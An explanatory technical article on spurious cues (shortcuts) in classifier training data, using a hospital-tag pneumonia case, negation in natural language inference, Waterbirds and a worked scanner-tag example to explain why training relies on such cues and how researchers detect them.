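# Spurious cues in training data and how to separate them from the signal a classifier should use

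## What a spurious cue is and what it means to remove one

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but that we have no reason to expect will do so elsewhere. A model that relies on such a cue can score well in testing and then fail on data from a new site or text by different writers. Researchers also use the terms "shortcut", "dataset bias" and "spurious correlation" to mean much the same thing.

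In a well-documented case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). On new scans from the same two institutions, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased scan above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. On scans from a third source, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

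Patients and labelling methods also differed between the hospitals, and the Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop alone is weak evidence about its cause. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by building training sets of equal size and equal overall disease rate, varying only how the disease was divided between the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

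The pneumonia network could exploit the hospital as a cue because the images reveal where they were taken. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. Heatmaps showed it responding to a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) attributes the response to the token to the pneumonia model, but the heatmaps came from the hospital-identifying one. Failures of this kind are also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

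### Classifiers, posteriors and loss

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a scan or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of labels. Most neural classifiers first compute an unnormalised score for each label, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The result is the posterior, the probability the model gives to each label after seeing the input x. For instance, logits of 2 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy" give posteriors of 0.88 and 0.12. Calibration is how well these probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 88% of the scans given a 0.88 probability of disease show disease.

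Training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. In the case just given, the loss is 0.13 if the scan is diseased and 2.13 if it is healthy. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct label, not on which features led to it, so training can teach the model to use a hospital token that lowers the average loss just as it can teach it to use a shadow on the lung.

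### Spurious for which task, and where

The intended signal is the set of features whose relation to the label should hold wherever people use the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier, where the car's body is the signal and the highway behind it is a spurious cue.

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) distinguish cues from signal using two distributions, P for the training data and Q for the data the model is used on. They divide the input into a cue b and a signal g. The signal has the same distribution given the label in both, P(g | y) = Q(g | y), but the cue predicts the label differently, P(y | b) ≠ Q(y | b). They also assume that the cue and the signal are conditionally independent given the label, so once the label is known, the cue gives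 no further information about the signal.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) states the condition on the cue as P(b | y) ≠ Q(b | y), whereas He and colleagues compare P(y | b) with Q(y | b). By Bayes' rule, the two conditions agree as long as labels and cues are each as common in use as in training. They differ when the only change is that the disease becomes rarer. P(y | b) then shifts for every informative feature, so He and colleagues' condition on the cue, taken alone, would count even a lung lesion as spurious.

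An example is aligned if the cue points to the right label and conflicting if it points to a wrong one. An in-distribution test set has the same proportions of aligned and conflicting examples as the training set. In a shifted test set, the cue no longer predicts the label as it did in training.

Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation without a direct causal link. The correlation between tides and the brightness of the night is spurious in this sense, because the phase of the moon drives both, but Bell and Wang point out that it is stable enough to be useful for prediction. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common test, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation generalises to new data. Other tests were whether it is relevant to the task (104 papers), whether it does harm (80) and whether a human would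 use it (53). Some papers used several tests.

Generalisation is the most workable of these, but someone has to name the change of distribution that matters, such as a different scanner or a different group of writers. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation survives every possible change, so a demand for unlimited generalisation would make all correlations spurious. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that people also choose the task, rather than finding it in the data.

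Zech and colleagues describe a case where both choices matter. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes are common on scans labelled "collapsed lung", and a classifier may detect the tube rather than the collapse. Such a classifier could generalise well, because hospitals everywhere use tubes. But it would be little help in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. The same cue might do no harm if the classifier is used to sort an archive of past cases.

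### Natural language inference and the word "not"

Much of the research on spurious cues in text uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails that a man is making music, contradicts the claim that the stage is empty, and leaves open whether the man is famous.

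In the main NLI datasets, paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise, so words like "not" and "never" became associated with the contradiction label. He et al. give an example of the resulting error, in which a model predicts that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats".

Deleting every "not" would not fix the bias, because the word changes what a sentence means. He et al. locate the bias in the relation between the feature and the label, not in the feature itself. How often negation occurs may also vary between datasets and the settings where a model is used, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes, so a model that relies on negation being rare has not mastered the language either.

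*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes spurious features using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one in question. For a director's name in a film review, both probabilities are low. The word "not" in a contradiction is often necessary for the label but seldom sufficient.

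A classifier should treat the two kinds of cue differently. Swapping one director for another should leave a sentiment prediction unchanged, but swapping "not" for "also" often should change it. In the second case, the fault to look for is that the model ignores the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that, read strictly, this definition makes nearly every feature of language spurious, since context can modify almost anything.

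Six datasets recur in this research:

- SNLI contains about 549,000 NLI training pairs, with premises from image captions.
- MNLI is a similar collection of about 393,000 training pairs in a broader range of styles and topics.
- HANS is a test set for NLI models in which the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, in some pairs with entailment and in others without, so word overlap alone cannot settle the answer.
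- FEVER-Symmetric tests fact-checking models by pairing each claim both with evidence that supports it and with evidence that refutes it, which makes the wording of the claim useless on its own.
- VQA-CP consists of questions about images, divided so that the usual answers to a given type of question differ between training and test.
- Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background as the cue.

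Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from two existing photograph collections. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of water birds in the training set appear on water and 95% of land birds on land, while the validation and test sets split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. An ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% accuracy in-distribution but 60.0% on its worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

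### A worked example: the scanner tag

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 training scans, half of which show disease. A scanner tag, the spurious cue, appears on 90% of the diseased scans and 10% of the healthy ones. A lesion, the intended signal, appears on 80% of the diseased scans and 20% of the healthy ones. Tag and lesion are independent given the label, so the number of diseased scans with both is 500 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 360. The counts for the other combinations are calculated the same way.

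| Tag | Lesion | Diseased | Healthy | Total | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 360 | 10 | 370 | 97% |
| Yes | No | 90 | 40 | 130 | 69% |
| No | Yes | 40 | 90 | 130 | 31% |
| No | No | 10 | 360 | 370 | 3% |
| All | All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

The last column is the posterior probability of disease that a perfectly fitted model would give. A scan with a tag and no lesion gets 69%, and a scan with a lesion and no tag gets 31%. If the hospital calls every scan above 50% diseased, it will call all the scans with a tag diseased and no others, and the lesion will only change how confident the model is.

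Of the 1,000 scans, 900 are aligned (450 diseased with a tag and 450 healthy without one) and 100 are conflicting. A classifier that uses the tag is right on 900 scans, and one that uses the lesion is right on 800. At a second hospital, which puts the tag on half of its scans regardless of disease, the classifier that uses the tag is right half the time, while the one that uses the lesion is still right 80% of the time.

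*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* considers the standard setting, in which the signal predicts the training label perfectly but is harder to learn than the spurious cue. The lesion doesn't predict the label perfectly, so a model that ignores the tag loses ten points of accuracy at the hospital that supplied the scans. That loss is worth accepting only if the model will be used elsewhere or if the tagging may change.

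### Three meanings of removal

Removing a spurious cue can mean that predictions no longer depend on it, that the model's internal representation no longer contains it, or that harm to a group of people stops. A method that achieves one of these may not achieve the others.

A prediction is free of the scanner tag if adding or erasing the tag on a scan doesn't change the posterior. The model may still encode the tag internally. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, found this in photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and ultrasound to image blood in tissue. They trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease on images of 295 people from two machines of the same model line. When disease and machine were correlated in the training data, the classifier did well only on test data with a similar correlation. It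 leaned towards "diseased" for one machine and "healthy" for the other. After training on data without the correlation, error rates no longer differed significantly between the machines, but the network's early and middle layers still held considerable information about which machine had made the image. This did little harm to the diagnosis, though Bender and colleagues warn that it could matter if someone reuses those layers for another task.

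Removing a cue such as word overlap from a model's internal representation can be a mistake. Joshi and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier trained on that representation, to test whether overlap between premise and hypothesis could still be detected there. The probe was right 90.5% of the time after ordinary training and 91.5% after training on balanced data. When they projected the overlap information out of the representation, the model's accuracy fell sharply on the hardest group of examples, since comparing the sentences requires information about which words recur. Projecting out an irrelevant cue, a pair of exclamation marks planted in the data, lowered accuracy only slightly.

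A correlation can generalise and still do harm. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a mention of such a group is a true and stable predictor of toxic text. Bell and Wang point out that a moderation system that uses this correlation will also penalise innocent mentions. A model can also ignore a cue and still serve one group worse. If lesions were harder to see on images from the tagged scanner, a model that ignored the tag would still miss more disease among those patients. Whether that counts as unfair depends on the fairness criterion, for example whether it requires equal error rates.

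Whichever meaning of removal is intended, the steps are roughly the same: find the cue, model it, separate it from the signal and test the result. In the scanner case, the hospital first has to notice that the tag predicts disease. It can then build a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the tag alone, and use it to divide the posterior into a part due to the tag and a part due to the lesion. It uses that division to train the main model, which its doctors will use, so that the model does not rely on the tag. To test the main model, the hospital needs scans in which tag and disease are no longer correlated. Data from another hospital may not provide them, since that hospital may tag its scans in the same way. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied detectors that had seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals,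 and similarly concluded that evaluation on external data is not enough to show that a model relies on the disease.

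## Why ordinary training relies on the cue

Ordinary training picks up a spurious cue for two separate reasons. The statistical reason is that the cue is informative in the training data, so even a perfect posterior depends on it. The optimisation reason is that networks tend to learn an easy cue first and may keep relying on it even when the signal alone would predict every label.

### The statistical cause

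The scanner example shows the statistical cause without any neural network. Half the scans are diseased, so the odds of disease, P(diseased) / P(healthy), start at 1. The tag is nine times as common on diseased scans as on healthy ones, so its presence multiplies the odds by 9 and its absence by 1/9. The lesion multiplies them by 4 or 1/4. Because tag and lesion are independent given the label, the two factors combine by multiplication:

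odds of disease = (9 or 1/9) × (4 or 1/4)

For instance, a scan with a lesion and no tag has odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 0.31. The tag always outweighs the lesion because 9 is larger than 4. If the tag agreed with the label on only 75% of scans, its factor would be 3 and the lesion would decide every case.

The table gives the accuracy and average cross-entropy loss of three classifiers, each fitted perfectly to the first hospital's data. The "randomised" column describes the second hospital. With "reversed" tags, 10% of diseased scans and 90% of healthy ones have the tag.

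| Classifier uses | Tags as in training | Tags randomised | Tags reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and lesion | 90%, loss 0.25 | 50%, loss 0.88 | 10%, loss 1.51 |
| Tag only | 90%, loss 0.33 | 50%, loss 1.20 | 10%, loss 2.08 |
| Lesion only | 80%, loss 0.50 | 80%, loss 0.50 | 80%, loss 0.50 |

Using the tag as well as the lesion halves the training loss, from 0.50 to 0.25, so any procedure that minimises the loss will use both. At the second hospital, where the tags are random, the full posterior's loss rises to 0.88, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every scan a 50% chance of disease. The full posterior is also miscalibrated there. It still gives a scan with a tag and no lesion a 69% chance of disease, though the true figure is now 20%.

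More scans from the first hospital would not help, because they would only make the estimate of these odds more precise. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off between reliance on the cue and test loss for regression models, so relying on the cue can improve in-distribution performance.

### When the signal alone would be enough

The statistical cause does not explain every failure. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that in Waterbirds the bird's body determines the label. Once a model has identified the bird, the background adds no information about the label, so the perfect posterior ignores it and stays correct when backgrounds change. But networks trained in the ordinary way still use the background.

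The size of the problem depends heavily on how many conflicting examples the training data contains. In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary networks on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits labelled by shape, in which each digit usually has its own colour. On test data where colour was no guide to the label, accuracy was 94.9% after training with 20% conflicting examples and 43.7% after training with 0.5%. With 10% and 20% conflicting examples, the ordinary network beat all three debiasing methods in the comparison. Those methods assume that the signal is harder to learn than the cue, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues conclude that this was probably untrue at those percentages.

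### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it on artificial data in which several features each predicted the label. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to predict the label from that feature alone. In one dataset, a single straight cut could separate the two classes along one feature, while along several others the classes alternated in five bands.

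Scrambling the simplest feature after training lowered the networks' AUC to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while scrambling all the complex features and leaving the simplest intact kept the AUC at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result, and adding more complex features to the data made no difference.

In another experiment, each example joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from the CIFAR collection. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and that larger models, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this. The paper also revisits the task with a spectral analysis,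 which treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and finds that networks do generally learn features from the photograph. Both results may hold if a network encodes the vehicle but makes little use of it in its predictions.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that these demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because researchers lacked a general definition of a "feature". Their paper defines simplicity bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

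Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice between features as a problem of compression. A learner picks the model p with the lowest total description length,

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that the model's errors cost. A simple cue has a low L and a higher D, so it wins when data are scarce.

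Suppose that the lesion in the scanner example were perfect, present on every diseased scan and on no healthy one, but that describing it took 1,000 bits more than describing the tag. Predicting from the tag uses 0.47 bits per label, so the lesion would give the shorter total description after about 2,100 scans. Adding even more data can undo the gain. If the scans also contain complicated hospital-specific patterns that improve prediction, a learner with enough data will eventually use them, because they will save more bits than they take to describe. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched features in the order that the theory predicted.

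The optimiser also affects which feature a classifier relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating a model on small batches of examples, with a newer optimiser called Muon. The task was to classify images of digits with one added spurious pixel. SGD is biased towards the dominant feature, which helped it do better when the pixel was faint and the digit was dominant. Muon, which learned both features at the same time, did better when the pixel was bright.

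### The first step of training and gradient starvation

We can work out the gradient by hand for the scanner example. Suppose a model's logit for disease is a tag weight times the tag's value plus a lesion weight times the lesion's value, where each value is +1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every scan a probability of 0.5 and has an error of 0.5 on each. Each aligned scan pushes the tag weight up by its error, and each conflicting scan pushes it down by the same amount. The net push on the tag weight is therefore 900 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 = 400. The lesion matches the label on 800 scans, so the net push on its weight is 800 × 0.5 − 200 × 0.5 = 300.

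A perfect lesion would have a net pull of 500 and would start ahead of the tag. The tag can still win if it is more conspicuous. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the condition for a linear model with a perfect signal: the cue dominates early if

cue strength × (2 × share of aligned examples − 1) > signal strength.

Strength here means the size of the number that represents the feature in the model's input. With 90% of scans aligned, the tag needs to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the lesion.

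Suppose the tag is much stronger and the model learns it first, until the tag alone shifts the odds by a factor of 9. Aligned scans now get a probability of 0.9 for the right label, so their error is 0.1, while conflicting scans have an error of 0.9. The two groups pull on the tag equally in opposite directions, with 90 units each. But the pull towards the perfectly predictive lesion has dropped from 500 units to 180, because the tag has removed most of the error that the model would have used to learn the lesion. If only 10 of the 1,000 scans were conflicting, the same calculation would leave a pull of about 20 units towards the lesion.

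This effect is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a two-dimensional example, in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it used only the horizontal coordinate. It still ignored the vertical coordinate after longer training, and with weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

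*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In these models, the loss has higher curvature along directions that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning, so syntax dominates the updates and the model learns meaning much more slowly.

Whether the signal catches up depends on the data and the network. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network trained on data whose label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label on its own, which makes the signal hard to learn. A third input, the cue, matches the label on most examples. The network's reliance on both cue and signal grows exponentially at first, but the cue has a large head start, and once it controls the predictions it suppresses the signal's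 growth.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if conflicting examples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the signal if there were no cue. In their simulations with a larger share of conflicting examples, the network later learned the signal but kept the cue in a separate set of neurons.

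The conflicting examples make this recovery possible. In the scanner example, once the opposing pulls on the tag balance, each conflicting scan has nine times the error of an aligned one. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) predicts the same ratio from the number of examples when 90% are aligned. In one-layer models, the measured gradients gave ratios close to this, 8.8 and 10.6, and the models kept relying on the cue. In two-layer models, the ratios were 16.8 and 26.7, and the models could move to the true rule, apparently because the second layer had the capacity to learn it while the first retained the cue.

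### The preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias and gradient starvation are both incomplete explanations. In their view, simplicity bias describes the start of training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later, or why it relies on one feature over another that is equally simple.

In one experiment, each example had 300 input numbers: the signal, which always equalled the label (+1 or −1); a cue ten times as large, which matched the label 90% of the time; and 298 numbers of random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples was tested on data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model scored below 40% on the test, though it classified every training example correctly and its training loss was about one billionth. It was right on about 90% of the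 test examples where the cue matched the label and 30% of those where it didn't.

Puli and colleagues explain the reliance on the cue in terms of the margin, the score a model gives to the correct side of its decision boundary. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the "max-margin" solution, the one with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Because the cue is large, a small weight on it is enough to give the aligned examples this margin. The model then fits the few conflicting examples through their noise, which is useless on new data. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the perfect signal when conflicting examples are few, the noise has many dimensions and the cue is large enough.

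Some evidence from real images supports this account. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a cue for blond hair, changing only the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. In the better of two runs that Puli and colleagues compared, aligned and conflicting examples had similar losses and hence similar margins. The runs used the same data, so the statistical cause cannot explain the difference.

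Margins, too, are only part of the explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their target and so does not favour ever larger margins. Features shared by large clusters of examples still influenced the output more than features of small clusters. Lim and colleagues traced this to the spread of examples within each cluster. When the spread was very small, the relative size of the clusters stopped mattering. The network also learned the features of large clusters fastest.

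### The effect of model size

Larger models can memorise more, which can make them rely more on the cue. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes, giving extra weight to rare groups. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data.

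Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In the scanner example, the tag is wrong on 100 scans and the lesion on 200, so a model that must fit all 1,000 has less to memorise if it uses the tag. A small model cannot memorise the conflicting scans, so if they carry extra weight, it has to find a feature that works for them. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the worst group once aligned and conflicting examples were equally common.

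The harm from size therefore depends on the training objective. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image and text models without weighting the groups. Larger models were never worse on the worst group. Among pretrained models, the larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MNLI. On Waterbirds, for example, a 152-layer network had about 18% less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that models of every size did badly on the worst group when rare groups were given no extra weight.

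### Whether early training fixes the reliance

If networks learn the cue first, making it unreliable at the start of training might keep them from relying on it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a texture over photographs from ten classes and varied its "precision", the probability that the texture matched the label. They trained two networks from scratch, first at a chosen precision and then on data in which the texture was highly predictive. They then tested the networks on images whose texture pointed to a wrong class.

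| Precision in early training | Accuracy before cue-rich training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Early precision mattered a great deal at first, but a single epoch (one pass through the training data) of cue-rich training removed most of the benefit, and after 48 epochs every network followed the texture on every conflicting image. More of the benefit remained in a simpler task with textured digits, where a small convolutional network still had 63.3% accuracy on conflicting images after one cue-rich epoch if the early precision had been 0.25, compared with 12.5% if it had been 0.75.

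Degrading the images did not help as long as the texture still predicted the label. Networks first trained on such images misclassified every photograph whose texture conflicted with its label, even before the cue-rich stage. The textures were artificial, and Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to controlled tests of this kind. Within those limits, the results support keeping the cue unreliable throughout training, including any later fine-tuning.

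### What pretraining and scale have changed

Pretrained models start with features that can already distinguish many objects, so the signal should be easier for them to learn. Park and colleagues tested how much this helps by freezing six pretrained image models and fitting only a simple classifier on top, with raw pixels for comparison. When the texture matched the label only as often as chance, the classifiers averaged 56.9% accuracy on conflicting images. At a precision of 0.75 they averaged 44.9%, compared with 8.8% for the networks trained from scratch. When the texture always matched the label, accuracy fell to 11.4%, because the training data contained no conflicting examples and the labels gave the classifier no basis for choosing between the two features.

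Pretraining also does not guarantee that the signal is easier to learn than the cue. Lim and colleagues measured how easily a pretrained 18-layer network could learn different labellings of Waterbirds and CelebA. On both datasets, the labelling that followed the cue was easier to learn than the true one.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of the Tülu 3 language model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples, which contained accidental correlations. For instance, answers to requests with the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to be code without an introductory sentence. The smallest model picked up such correlations most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree, and there was no clear trend with size.

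## Finding the cue and building a model that sees only the cue

The most direct way to look for a spurious cue is the partial-input test. A researcher trains a classifier on a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label, then checks whether it beats a baseline that always guesses the most common label. In NLI, the classifier usually sees the hypothesis but not the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that this makes the task ill-defined, because the label describes a relation between the two sentences. If the classifier still beats the baseline, the hypotheses contain a cue that predicts the label.

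He and colleagues ran this test on SNLI and MNLI with three kinds of restricted input. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent. The last row shows BERT for comparison, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and fine-tuned here on both sentences.

| Input to the classifier | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guesses the most common label) | 34.2 | 35.4 |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8 | 52.5 |
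| Hand-built features, such as shared words, negation and difference in length | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Words of both sentences without their order ("bag of words") | 81.2 | 66.1 |
| Both sentences in full | 90.8 | 84.5 |

The hypothesis-only scores are the clearest evidence of a cue. The bag-of-words and hand-built classifiers score higher, but part of their accuracy may come from the intended signal. They receive words from both sentences, and He and colleagues point out that a bag of words still narrows down what the sentences can mean.

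In the scanner example, the hospital could crop each scan to the corner with the tag and train a classifier on the crops. This classifier would be right on 90% of scans, compared with 50% for guessing. But a classifier trained on crops of the lesion would also beat guessing, at 80%. The test shows that part of the input predicts the label, but someone still has to decide whether a classifier should use that part.

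*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful cue-only test also does not prove that a model trained on the full input uses the cue. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test that model, for example by changing only the cue in its input.

### Word statistics

A high score on partial input does not identify the cue, according to the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020). In text, researchers often narrow it down by counting how often each word occurs with each label. A common statistic is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

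PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. The same formula works for the scanner tag. The tag and the disease each occur on half of the scans and occur together on 45%, so their PMI is log₂(0.45 / 0.25), or 0.85 bits. The PMI between the lesion and the disease is 0.68 bits.

In SNLI and MNLI, some words in the hypothesis have high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with a label regardless of the premise. Negation words are one example. He and colleagues give "because" as another, since a crowd worker could write a neutral hypothesis by adding a cause to the premise.

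PMI is unreliable for rare words. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only once gets the highest possible score, 1.58 bits, for whichever label it happened to accompany. A significance test corrects for this:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the label's share of the whole dataset. Suppose half of the examples containing a word are contradictions, when a third would be expected. With 30 examples, z is 1.9, which could easily be luck for one word among thousands. With 3,000 examples, z is 19.

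### When the test finds nothing

A dataset can contain a spurious cue even if a model trained on only part of each input performs poorly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a trivial pattern may be visible only in the full input. In one group of its examples, hypotheses such as "A boy is crying" contradict the premise in some pairs and follow from it in others, so the hypothesis alone does not determine the label. But when the premise mentions a camera, the label is contradiction, presumably because children smile for photographs. A classifier could learn to look for "camera" in one sentence and "crying" in the other without comparing what the sentences mean.

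The test could miss a scanner tag in the same way. Suppose the hospital has two scanning rooms, each with 250 diseased and 250 healthy scans. In room A, technicians put the tag on 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones. In room B, they do the reverse. Across the hospital, half the diseased scans and half the healthy ones then have a tag, so a classifier that receives only the tag does no better than chance. A classifier that receives only the room also does no better than chance, but one that receives both is right 90% of the time.

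Networks exploit cues of this kind, at least to some extent. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) put coloured stripes behind handwritten digits and encoded the label in the colours of two separate stripes. An ordinary network scored 94.7% when the stripes matched the label, as they did in training, and 88.8% when the stripes were random. When the cue was a single background colour, accuracy fell much further, from 95.5% to 67.8%. The two drops are only loosely comparable because the striped images had four classes and the others had ten.

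The test also finds cues only in the part of the input that someone thought to isolate. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect that word overlap between the premise and hypothesis predicts entailment, since it never receives the premise.

### Finding cues in images and sound

In image datasets, where there are no words to count, researchers can often compare the labels with the files' metadata. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this for JPEG compression settings, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For the scanner tag and disease, V would be 0.8. Between JPEG settings and object class, it was only 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Yet networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded more of the metadata than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k,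 and differences in compression disrupted their object recognition more.

The two collections differ in other ways too, so Stojnić and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They recompressed the ImageNet-1k images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one combination to each class, and varied how often images received their class's combination. When the settings were uncorrelated with class, a probe could predict an image's JPEG settings from the trained network only slightly better than chance. As the correlation grew, the probe became more accurate and the network's object recognition became more sensitive to compression. Probes for resizing, camera make and aperture also improved, although the experiment had not tied any of these to the classes. A person looking at the photographs would not notice the traces that these probes detected.

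Someone who already suspects a cue may next want to find where it is in the image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares three networks: the one under audit, a "balanced" network trained to predict the same label from data in which the label and suspected cue are roughly uncorrelated, and a "cue" network trained to predict the cue. For each image, an attribution map scores how much each region contributed to a network's prediction. A region counts as evidence of a shortcut if the audited and cue networks agree on it more than expected given the balanced network. The method then sorts the images into "shortcut groups" with similar maps.

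In chest X-rays, where the patient's sex was the cue for fluid around the lungs, the shortcut maps centred on the breast shadow and areas below the lungs. In CelebA, the audited network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images in one group. Nine of the ten people were men and eight were blond, and blond men were rare in training. Achara and colleagues chose to display this group because of its errors, but the groups also helped identify likely errors in held-out images. When they used each group's error rate to select the riskiest 20% of those images, the selection contained a substantially larger share of the errors than a random 20% would.

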